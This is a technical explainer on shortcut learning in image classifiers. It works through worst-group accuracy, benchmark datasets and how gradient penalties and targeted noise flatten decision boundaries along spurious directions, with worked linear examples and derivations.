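# Flat decision boundaries along spurious directions: what flatness regularisation can and cannot guarantee for out-of-distribution accuracy

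## Shortcuts, worst-group accuracy and what a flat boundary means

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Shortcut learning is a failure in which the classifier relies on a feature (the shortcut) that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data change. One family of remedies adds a term to the training objective so that the classifier's output changes less when the shortcut changes. If this works, the decision boundary (the surface in the space of inputs where the predicted class switches) becomes parallel to the direction in which the shortcut varies, so changing the shortcut no longer changes the predicted class. Researchers call this flattening the boundary and hope it will raise accuracy on data where the shortcut misleads.

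### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built what is now the standard example. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly, but it misclassifies every waterbird over land, such as a gull in a forest, and every landbird over water.

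The bird's appearance is the core feature, whose link to the label is meant to hold in every setting of interest. The background is the shortcut, or spurious feature. These roles depend on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that for somebody sorting pictures by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one. Some shortcuts come from the world, such as waterbirds spending their time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. Images and labels alone don't determine which features are spurious, so somebody has to supply that knowledge, either directly or through an assumption.

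Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training data, whether the model lowers that loss by using the bird or the background. According to the survey, models often rely on the shortcut because it tends to be simpler than the core feature and can be less noisy. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a two-layer network, though only for one artificial data distribution and not for photographs. In that distribution, the true label depends on whether two coordinates agree, and the shortcut is a single third coordinate. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. When the shortcut matches the label in nearly all examples, the trained network is right on almost every example where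 the two match and wrong on almost every example where they don't.

### Groups and two kinds of accuracy

Average accuracy hides the problem, so Sagawa and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy. They divided the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value (four for the birds), and took the lowest accuracy over all groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and lose about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. In their experiments, an ordinarily trained network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

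There is a mathematical reason to care about the minimum. Suppose new data contain the same groups in different proportions, with group $g$ making up a share $q_g$. Accuracy on the new data is then

$$\text{Acc}(q)=\sum_g q_g\,\text{Acc}_g \;\ge\; \min_g \text{Acc}_g ,$$

so worst-group accuracy is a floor under every possible remix of the groups. The floor holds only while the images inside each group remain the same kind of images.

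Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is broader than worst-group accuracy because it covers data that differ from the training data in any way. A test set with more waterbirds on land is out of distribution, but it only changes the proportions of the training groups, so worst-group accuracy is still a lower bound on accuracy. Slides from a hospital that contributed nothing to training are also out of distribution, but no mix of the training groups produces them, so worst-group accuracy gives no lower bound.

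### The datasets

Six datasets recur in this literature, and several exist in more than one version.

ColorMNIST comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Handwritten digits 0–4 get one label and 5–9 the other, and a random 25% of the labels are then flipped. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour matches the noisy label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the training set, but in only 10% of test images. Since shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, a model that ignores colour can score at most 75%. Because of the label noise, a colour that matches the label 90% of the time predicts it better than shape does in training, and the most accurate rule given both follows colour whenever the two disagree. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025), which flattens boundaries with targeted noise, uses a single training set with the 90% match.

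Waterbirds is the bird dataset above. Its validation and test sets split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background drops from 95% in training to 50% on these sets. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, though, usually weights the test groups by their training proportions, following Sagawa and colleagues. Pal and colleagues also train on a harder version without either minority group.

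The usual task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is to predict whether the hair is blond, with gender as the shortcut. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that 94% of the images labelled blond show women. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node tissue, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. In the version from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, the training patches come from three hospitals, the validation patches from a fourth and the test patches from a fifth. Pal and colleagues treat the hospital as a shortcut correlated with the label, but the strength of that correlation is unclear. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that the training and test sets hold equal numbers of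 tumour and normal patches, but these totals don't show how the classes are divided between hospitals.

ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) contains close-up photographs of cancerous and non-cancerous skin lesions. About half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch, so a patch predicts a harmless lesion. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) lists three groups: harmless with a patch, harmless without one, and cancerous. A doctor would worry most about a model's accuracy on cancerous lesions beside a patch, but worst-group accuracy on ISIC can't measure this because no group covers that case.

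Decoy-MNIST adds grey squares to the corners of digit images. Their shade depends on the digit in training and is random at test. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with a square of brightness $255-25y$ in each corner for digit $y$, whereas the 2017 original has one square in a random corner. Heo and colleagues use the same name for a different dataset, in which a colour block that reveals the label fills half the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. Scores on these versions are not comparable.

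### Sensitivity in symbols

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, before the last layers assign a class. Here $z$ denotes that list, or the raw pixels if a method works on those, and $f(z)$ denotes the outputs, one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Flattening can help only if the representation contains the core feature, so that the network can use it instead of the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because they found that ordinary training left good information about the core features in the representation even where the network's decisions relied on the shortcut.

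Let $u$ be the shortcut direction, a vector of length one along which $z$ moves when only the shortcut changes. The directional derivative

$$D_u f(z)=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(z+hu)-f(z)}{h}$$

measures how fast the scores change per unit of movement along $u$. This is the sensitivity along $u$. The Jacobian $J_f(z)$ is a table with one row per class and one column per coordinate of $z$, and its entry in row $c$ and column $i$ is $\partial f_c/\partial z_i$, the rate at which score $c$ changes with coordinate $i$. It holds the sensitivity in every direction at once, since $D_u f(z)=J_f(z)\,u$. If the shortcut happens to occupy coordinate $i$ alone, then $J_f(z)\,u$ is just column $i$. A sensitivity penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the squared length of this vector.

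With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters, $s(z)=f_1(z)-f_0(z)$, and the decision boundary is the set where $s(z)=0$. The boundary is flat along $u$ when it runs parallel to $u$, so that no movement along $u$ crosses it. This is a weaker condition than zero sensitivity to $u$ everywhere, because the classifier's confidence can change with the background while its predicted class stays the same.

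### Three things called flatness

We can represent each bird image as a point in a plane. The horizontal axis $x_1$ measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and the vertical axis $x_2$ measures how watery the background is. Most training points lie at the lower left (landbirds on land) and the upper right (waterbirds on water), with a few in the other two corners.

A classifier that labels everything above a horizontal line through the middle a waterbird has the score $s=x_2$. The line is straight, but the decision depends only on the background, with sensitivity 1 along the shortcut and 0 along the core feature. A vertical line, $s=x_1$, is equally straight and ignores the background completely. The vertical line is the one that is "flat" along the shortcut, because flat means parallel to the shortcut axis. A diagonal line, $s=x_1+x_2$, is also straight and uses both features equally.

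So low sensitivity along a direction is different from low curvature of the boundary. Curvature concerns second derivatives, which describe how much the boundary bends. A boundary can also bend without being sensitive to the shortcut. Suppose we add a second core feature $x_3$, say the length of the bill, and let the boundary be $x_3=x_1^2$. This boundary is curved, but it is flat along the shortcut because it does not depend on $x_2$. Pal and colleagues distinguish the two properties in their mathematics. Their training method produces a slope term and a curvature term, and for a classifier that is locally affine (a straight-line function near the point in question), the curvature term vanishes while the slope term remains.

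In its third sense, "flat" describes how the training loss changes with the network's weights while the data stay fixed. A solution is flat in this sense if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Such a solution can still depend entirely on the shortcut. One example is the score $s=w\,x_2$, with a single weight $w$, trained on data in which the background always matches the bird. Under the usual logistic loss, the loss and its first and second derivatives with respect to $w$ all shrink towards zero as $w$ grows. The solution therefore becomes arbitrarily flat in weight space while using only the background.

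Avoiding shortcuts requires low sensitivity along the spurious direction $u$, but low sensitivity does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that labels every image "landbird" has zero sensitivity in every direction and zero worst-group accuracy.

### The claim, step by step

The claim that penalising sensitivity along the shortcut direction improves accuracy when the data shift depends on four steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

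1. The direction is right. The vector $u$ has to be the way examples really move when the shortcut changes and nothing else does. For a coloured digit this is easy to imagine. For Waterbirds, swapping a lake for a bamboo forest alters thousands of pixels, differently in each picture, and a single straight direction may capture only part of that.

2. The penalty lowers the sensitivity there. The rest of the training loss still rewards use of the shortcut, so the outcome depends on how heavily the penalty weighs. There is also a cheap way to comply: halving every score halves the sensitivity and leaves the boundary exactly where it was. To turn the boundary, sensitivity along the shortcut has to fall relative to sensitivity along the core feature.

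3. The low sensitivity holds away from the training points. A derivative describes the immediate neighbourhood of a point, whereas a change of background is a long move. The change in output over a distance $t$ is
$$f(z+tu)-f(z)=\int_0^t J_f(z+au)\,u\;da,$$
and a penalty at the training points controls the integrand only near $a=0$. Heo and colleagues showed the gap on two-dimensional toy data with the shortcut on the vertical axis. With a gradient penalty and no further smoothing, their small network had a boundary that was nearly vertical at all the training points but curved overall, so its answers still varied with the shortcut. Strong smoothing of the whole model straightened it.

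4. The test data differ from the training data only along that direction. In ColorMNIST this is true by construction, since only the colouring rule changes. A new hospital in Camelyon17 brings different patients, tissue preparation, scanners and stains all at once, as *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists them. A boundary perfectly flat along the stain direction offers no protection against a change of scanner that moves the images some other way.

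## How a sensitivity penalty turns the boundary

### A linear example

A two-feature example lets us calculate how large the penalty weight must be before the boundary turns. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature $x_1$ is the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shortcut $x_2$ is the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is the more reliable feature in training. At test time, the shortcut either agrees with the label as before or is reversed, equalling $-y$ plus the same noise.

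The classifier computes $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of $s$. Its boundary is a straight line. Its sensitivity along the shortcut is $w_2$ at every point, so lowering it at the training points lowers it everywhere. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the accuracies are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{agrees}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2/4}}\right),\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{reversed}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2/4}}\right),$$

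where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$. Only the ratio of the weights matters. The best weights for the training data are inversely proportional to the noise variances, 1 and 0.25, which gives a ratio of 1 to 4. With those weights the classifier is right 98.7% of the time where the shortcut agrees and 9% of the time where it is reversed.

Now add a sensitivity penalty. Squared error is the easiest loss to solve by hand:

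$$\min_{w_1,w_2}\; \mathbb E\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2\big]+\lambda w_2^2 .$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $2w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_1+(1.25+\lambda)w_2=1$, and therefore

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=\frac{1}{0.25+\lambda}.$$

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Shortcut weight when core weight is 1 | Angle between boundary and shortcut axis | Accuracy, shortcut agrees | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
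| 0 | 4 | 76° | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 63° | 98.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 45° | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.75 | 0.5 | 27° | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| 3.75 | 0.25 | 14° | 89.3% | 77.2% |
| no upper limit | 0 | 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% |

As the penalty grows, the boundary turns from nearly perpendicular to the shortcut axis to parallel to it. A weak penalty turns it only part of the way. At $\lambda=0.75$, the sensitivity $w_2$ has halved from 2/3 to 1/3 and the core weight has doubled, but accuracy on reversed examples is still only at chance. With any smaller penalty, it is below chance. Further improvement is also slow, with about 7 points still to gain at $\lambda=3.75$.

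Shrinking every score would reduce the penalty without moving the boundary, but it is a poor solution here because squared error rewards scores close to $+1$ and $-1$. In the limit, the penalty lowers accuracy by 14.6 points where the shortcut agrees with the label. It improves average accuracy only if the shortcut is reversed in more than about 16% of the test examples. It always improves worst-group accuracy, raising it to 84.1%, the highest any choice of weights can achieve.

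### Penalising the gradient at marked inputs

In a neural network the sensitivity differs from point to point, so the penalty has to be a sum over training examples. This idea is older than the literature on shortcuts. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop* (1992), trained networks to read handwritten digits and wanted the output to stay the same under small rotations and shifts. For each image $x$ and each transformation $i$ they computed a tangent vector $t_i(x)$, the direction in pixel space in which the image starts to move. To get it for a rotation, one rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle. For transformations that should leave the output unchanged, the extra loss term is

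$$E_r(x)=\sum_i \big\| J_f(x)\,t_i(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

multiplied by a weight that they called "tremendously important". The tangent vector is different for every image, which a single fixed shortcut direction does not allow for. Sensitivities also add up linearly, so a network that is insensitive to small horizontal and vertical shifts is insensitive to small diagonal ones as well.

The usual alternative was to train on distorted copies of the images. In a small curve-fitting test, Simard and colleagues needed about 1,300 passes through the data with the derivative penalty and 8,000 with extra copies. The copies also had to stay close to the originals, because larger changes could alter the right answer, as when a 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9. A shortcut such as the background can change by any amount and a gull is still a gull, so a penalty on sensitivity to small changes suits rotations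 better than backgrounds.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the method on misleading features. A person marks the input coordinates that should not matter, by setting $A_{nd}=1$ if coordinate $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. With $\hat y_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the loss is

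$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, the second is the sensitivity penalty, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues also considered forcing the gradient to be large on relevant inputs, but rejected this because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be, and it should be small far from the boundary. They penalised sensitivity to the marked inputs rather than deleting them because people's marks can be imprecise. In most experiments they set $\lambda_1=1000$, which made the classification loss and the sensitivity penalty similar in size.

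With two classes, the penalty simplifies. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1 and $s$ the difference between the two scores. The derivative of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ with respect to $s$ is $1-2p$, so a marked coordinate contributes

$$(1-2p)^2\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}\right)^2 .$$

The factor in front is close to 1 for confident predictions and zero on the decision boundary. The penalty therefore acts on the slope at examples away from the boundary. It turns the boundary only to the extent that changing the slope at those examples also changes the slope at the boundary. This always happens in a linear model but may not happen in a flexible network.

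Their toy experiment reproduces the middle rows of the table above. They generated colour images, five pixels by five, in two classes that either of two rules could tell apart. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty weights and numbers of marked examples, the network mixed the two rules.

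### Penalising a direction inside the network

Marking pixels works for a coloured patch in a corner. It doesn't work for a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a change in brightness, because marking every pixel penalises the core feature as well. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore applied the penalty to the network's representation, in a method called RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation). They cut the network at a chosen layer, where $a(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and $\tilde f$ stands for the layers that follow. The shortcut direction is a concept activation vector $h$, which they estimate from examples with and without the shortcut. For a single output the penalty is

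$$L_{RR}(x)=\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2 ,$$

which is the squared directional derivative along $h$.

With several classes, Dreyer and colleagues multiply the scores by a vector $m$ and sum them before taking the gradient. Setting every entry of $m$ to 1 has a flaw. If moving along $h$ raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero, although the decision depends heavily on the shortcut. They found that drawing each entry at random as $+1$ or $-1$ works better. One likely reason is that the cross terms then cancel on average,

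$$\mathbb E_m\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k\,\nabla_a\tilde f_k\cdot h\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_k\big(\nabla_a\tilde f_k\cdot h\big)^2,$$

so that sensitivities with opposite signs can no longer hide each other. The vector $m$ can also restrict the penalty to one class. In one experiment the shortcut was a timestamp on photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Penalising only the tench score stopped the network from using timestamps to recognise fish, without hurting its accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks.

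All layers up to and including the chosen one must stay frozen during this training. The vector $h$ gives the shortcut's direction in the representation at the time $h$ was estimated. If these layers kept changing, they could move the shortcut to another direction, and the penalty would still apply to the old one. Freezing prevents this, but then training can only change how the later layers use the representation, so it cannot recover a core feature that the frozen layers have already discarded.

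In the linear example, a heavier penalty always helped on reversed examples. When Dreyer and colleagues raised the penalty weight, however, accuracy on images with the shortcut first rose and then fell, along with overall accuracy. They expect this harm when $h$ is slightly inaccurate or when the shortcut overlaps with useful directions. The linear example avoids both problems because its shortcut has its own coordinate.

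The penalty needs a partial backward pass to compute the gradient, which added about 20% to training time for VGG-16, an image network. The pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues needs a full backward pass, which added about 73%.

### Adding noise along chosen axes

Pal and colleagues do not compute a gradient penalty at all. Their method, SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization), shakes the representation and trains the classifier not to respond. The representation comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$ and rebuilds the image from them, with an added pressure for the numbers to vary independently. Each coordinate $i$ gets a shortcut score $v_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the strength of its correlation with the label. Training then adds noise in proportion to the score,

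$$\bar z_i=z_i+\alpha\,v_i\,e_i ,\qquad e_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall noise level. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{VAE}}+\mathbb E_e\big[\ell(f(\bar z),y)\big]+\lambda_{\text{cons}}\,\mathbb E_e\big[\|f(z)-f(\bar z)\|^2\big].$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{VAE}}$ is the autoencoder's own loss. The middle term is the ordinary classification loss on the noisy representation. The last term, the consistency loss, grows with the gap between the scores for the clean and the noisy version of the same image. Each training step uses one random draw of the noise, and at test time there is none. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the consistency loss as a distance between the noisy scores and the label. That contradicts both the equation and the theorem below, so it is probably a slip.)

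SITAR trains the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that produces $z$, on the classification and consistency losses as well as the autoencoder's own loss. It recomputes the scores $v_i$ for every batch, so the noise can follow a shortcut that moves to different coordinates. In principle, the encoder could get round the penalty by spreading the two colours further apart. Stretching a coordinate doesn't change its correlation, so the noise would stay the same size and have less effect. The autoencoder's loss works against this by pulling every coordinate towards a standard spread.

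### Why noise acts as a penalty

In the linear example, adding noise and adding a penalty are the same thing. Let $\xi$ be noise with mean zero and variance $\lambda$, independent of everything else. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2(x_2+\xi))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2\big]+\lambda w_2^2 .$$

The table above therefore also describes training with noise on the shortcut. At $\lambda=0.75$, the added noise raises the shortcut's noise variance from 0.25 to 1. The shortcut is then as noisy as the core feature, and training gives the two equal weight.

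Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when the model is curved. (Tikhonov regularisation is a penalty on squared derivatives.) Take one output $f$, the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, and small noise $\xi_i$ on each input coordinate, with mean zero, variance $\eta^2$ and no correlation between coordinates. The noise changes the output by

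$$\delta\approx\sum_i\xi_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i\partial z_j}.$$

Averaged over the noise, the part with a single $\xi_i$ vanishes and only the products of a coordinate's noise with itself survive. This leaves

$$\mathbb E[\delta]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i^2},\qquad \mathbb E[\delta^2]\approx\eta^2\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\Big)^2 .$$

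The loss with noise is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2+(f-y)\,\delta+\tfrac12\delta^2$, so its average is

$$\frac12(f-y)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\Big)^2+(f-y)\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i^2}\Big].$$

The squared slope is a sensitivity penalty. The other term depends on curvature and can have either sign, so it isn't a penalty, and minimising it directly could push the loss down without limit. (Bishop's formula for squared error has an extra factor of one half in front of the curvature term, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect his argument.)

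Bishop showed that the curvature term drops out to order $\eta^2$ at the minimum. Without noise, the best prediction at each point is the average label there. Small noise shifts this prediction by an amount of order $\eta^2$, so the average of $f-y$ there is also of order $\eta^2$. The curvature term contains this average and a further factor of $\eta^2$, so it is of order $\eta^4$. The argument requires small noise and a network flexible enough to reach the best prediction. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies the same second-order expansion to impulse noise in images.

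SITAR's theorem follows from the same steps with two changes. The noise has variance $\alpha^2v_i^2$ along coordinate $i$ in place of the uniform $\eta^2$, and the classifier has several scores and the cross-entropy loss $\ell$, the usual loss for classification. Write $J_i$ for column $i$ of the Jacobian, $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives. The average change in the scores contributes through $g$, and their average squared change contributes through $H$. The consistency loss is an average squared change to begin with, so it contributes $\lambda_{\text{cons}}\,\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\|J_i\|^2$. Together,

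$$\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}\approx\ell(f(z),y)+\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\Big[\tfrac12J_i^{\top}HJ_i+\lambda_{\text{cons}}\|J_i\|^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\;g^{\top}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i^2}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Pal and colleagues with the curvature term written out. Both terms in the square brackets are nonnegative slope penalties. The factor $v_i^2$ makes them heaviest on the coordinates most correlated with the label, so a coordinate with a score of 0.7 gets 49 times the penalty of one with a score of 0.1.

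### Where the theorem and the method part ways

Pal and colleagues state the theorem in two forms. The shorter one omits the curvature term because its proof assumes that the average change in the scores is zero, which is true only if the classifier is locally linear. An appendix includes the term and describes it as a regulariser that "penalizes" curvature, but this is not quite right. For cross-entropy, the entry of $g$ for a class is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the correct one, so it is negative for the correct class and positive for the others. Training can therefore lower the loss by bending the correct class's score upwards along the shortcut axis, which means the term rewards some curvature and penalises the rest.

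Bishop's reason for dropping the term doesn't apply to SITAR. He assumes that noise moves the solution only slightly from the one found without noise. Training without noise produces a classifier that uses the shortcut, and SITAR is meant to end up far from that classifier.

The appendix also argues for a smooth activation function, GELU, over the more common ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the curvature term disappears. The authors think this undermines the targeting, but this seems doubtful because the slope penalties remain in a ReLU network and carry the same factor $v_i^2$.

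The theorem also assumes small noise. In the experiments that train the autoencoder directly on images, $\alpha$ is 0.01 for Waterbirds, 0.1 for CelebA and Camelyon17, and 1 for ColorMNIST. The ColorMNIST noise isn't small, because the autoencoder pulls its coordinates towards a standard deviation of 1. Smaller noise makes the theorem's approximation safer but the penalty weaker, and Waterbirds has both the smallest noise and the weakest penalty. For a coordinate with $v_i=1$, the consistency loss weights the squared slope by $\alpha^2\lambda_{\text{cons}}$, which is 10 on ColorMNIST, 0.5 on Camelyon17, 0.1 on CelebA and 0.001 on Waterbirds.

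There is some evidence that the expansion still holds for larger noise. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) added noise to every layer except the last in networks with 256 neurons per layer. They compared the slope penalty with everything the expansion leaves out, including curvature. At the start of training, the slope penalty was larger for every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 steps. But the noise was the same in all directions, and the first 100 steps are weak evidence about a fully trained network, which may be much more curved.

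The method may still work at $\alpha=1$ even if the expansion fails there. With large noise, the exact consistency loss compares scores at points some distance apart, so it may handle a large change, such as a change of colour, better than the gradient penalty that replaces it in the theorem. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) takes a similar approach, evaluating a Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs. Its expansion shows that this also penalises higher-order derivatives without requiring them to be computed.

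An ablation on ColorMNIST fits poorly with the theorem. Pal and colleagues varied $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ and held $\alpha$ at 1. With $\lambda_{\text{cons}}=0$ the noise was still there, but the method did no better on reversed colours than ordinary training. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 brought modest gains, and values from 1 to 10 brought large ones. By the theorem, however, the noise alone is enough to keep the penalty $\tfrac12J_i^{\top}HJ_i$ in place, and Pal and colleagues write that any non-zero $\alpha$ switches the targeted penalty on.

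Noise alone gives a very small penalty. With two classes, $\tfrac12J_i^{\top}HJ_i$ equals $\tfrac12p(1-p)$ times the squared slope of $s$. That factor is at most 1/8, and it falls to about 1/200 when the classifier is 99% confident. The consistency loss with $\lambda_{\text{cons}}=10$ contributes at least 5 times the squared slope, however confident the classifier is, which makes it at least 40 times the noise penalty.

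A rough calculation that doesn't use the expansion supports the same conclusion. Suppose the colour coordinate is $+1$ for one colour and $-1$ for the other, and ignore the autoencoder's own randomness. Pal and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.72 between this coordinate and the label, so at $\alpha=1$ the noise on it has a standard deviation of 0.72. The colours are 2 apart, so they are still easy to distinguish most of the time. Given a clean colour at test time, the best classifier for such noisy data assigns odds of about 7.6 to 1 in favour of the label that usually goes with that colour. The digit's shape gives odds of at most 3 to 1, so the classifier follows the colour whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy on the reversed test set stays near 10%. Noise alone would make the classifier follow shape only if $\alpha$ exceeded roughly 1.6.

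On these numbers, the ablation is consistent with the theorem, because noise at $\alpha=1$ adds a penalty too weak to turn the boundary, as in the upper rows of the linear table. The consistency loss succeeds at the same noise level because it penalises any response to colour, even one that improves the prediction.

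## How the direction to penalise is chosen

In the linear example, the shortcut has its own coordinate, so we know which weight to penalise. In a photograph or a network's representation, we first have to find the shortcut direction. People can mark the shortcut on the images, label examples that contain it, or edit images so that only the shortcut changes. Other methods search for it automatically, using the model's mistakes or correlations with the label. These methods save labour, but they rely on an assumption about the data instead of a person's knowledge to decide what is spurious.

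### Masks on the input

The penalty of Ross and colleagues needs a mask for every marked image. Outlining the band-aid by hand in a photograph of a skin lesion gives an accurate mask, but doing this for thousands of images is slow. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) automates most of this work. People only identify which images contain the artefact, using tools that group images with similar model explanations. A linear classifier trained on those labels gives a concept activation vector (CAV), and a backward pass through the network traces the vector's response to the pixels that caused it. Thresholding the resulting heatmap produces a mask.

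With such masks, a gradient penalty reduced the share of a VGG-16 network's relevance that fell on band-aids from 45.5% to 14.3%, where relevance is an estimate of how much each pixel contributed to the output. Accuracy on images with a band-aid pasted in rose from 71.5% to 74.4%, while accuracy on the original test images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%.

Pahde and colleagues also changed the form of the penalty. With $M$ for the mask and $f$ for the score of the predicted class, they used

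$$L=\frac{|\nabla_x f|\cdot M}{\|\nabla_x f\|\,\|M\|} .$$

They used the division for stability, because the gradients of deep networks vary a lot. The division also stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking every score, since shrinking them all leaves the ratio unchanged. To lower the penalty, the network has to reduce its sensitivity to the artefact relative to everything else.

Masks work only if the shortcut is in a specific part of the image. Dreyer and colleagues tested the masked gradient penalty on two shortcuts that aren't, extra brightness in hand X-rays and a text message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values of skin photographs. The penalty tended to fail on both, and the networks' attention moved to arbitrary features. Even a shortcut with a specific location can be hard to notice. For example, radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to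 show which side of the body it is. Hands in the bone-age dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the "L" looks larger beside a young child's hand, and a model can estimate age from it. Only one of the two search tools in *Reveal to Revise* found this shortcut.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples

Computing a CAV requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains the shortcut. The usual method runs the images with and without the shortcut through the network up to a chosen layer, trains a linear classifier to separate the two clusters of activations, and uses its weight vector as the shortcut direction. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the direction that best separates two clusters need not point from one to the other.

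A small example shows why. Suppose one coordinate of the representation, $a_1$, responds both to a coloured patch and to the overall brightness of the photograph, while a second coordinate, $a_2$, responds to brightness alone. With $t=1$ if there is a patch, $t=0$ if there isn't, and $d$ for brightness,

$$a_1=t+d,\qquad a_2=d .$$

The clusters overlap on $a_1$ alone, because a bright photograph without a patch can have a similar value to a dark one with a patch. Subtracting $a_2$ removes the brightness and leaves exactly $t$, so the best separator has the weight vector $(1,-1)$. But adding a patch changes only $a_1$, which moves the representation along $(1,0)$. The two directions are 45° apart (a cosine of 0.71) because the separator also has to cancel brightness.

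If both clusters have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the best linear separator is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. It points along $\Delta$ if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every coordinate, but usually not otherwise.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call the separator a filter and the actual direction of movement a pattern. They show that filters depend on the units of measurement. Multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 makes the shift between clusters along it 1,000 times larger but the filter's weight on it 1,000 times smaller, because the smaller weight now has the same effect. Small accidental weights on other coordinates can then dominate the filter.

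The alternative is the correlation-based vector, which Dreyer and colleagues call a signal-CAV:

$$h=\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)(t_n-\bar t),$$

where $a_n$ is the representation of image $n$ and bars denote averages. With yes-or-no labels, this is the mean of the images with the shortcut minus the mean of those without, times a constant. In the patch example it gives $(1,0)$, provided that brightness is unrelated to the patch.

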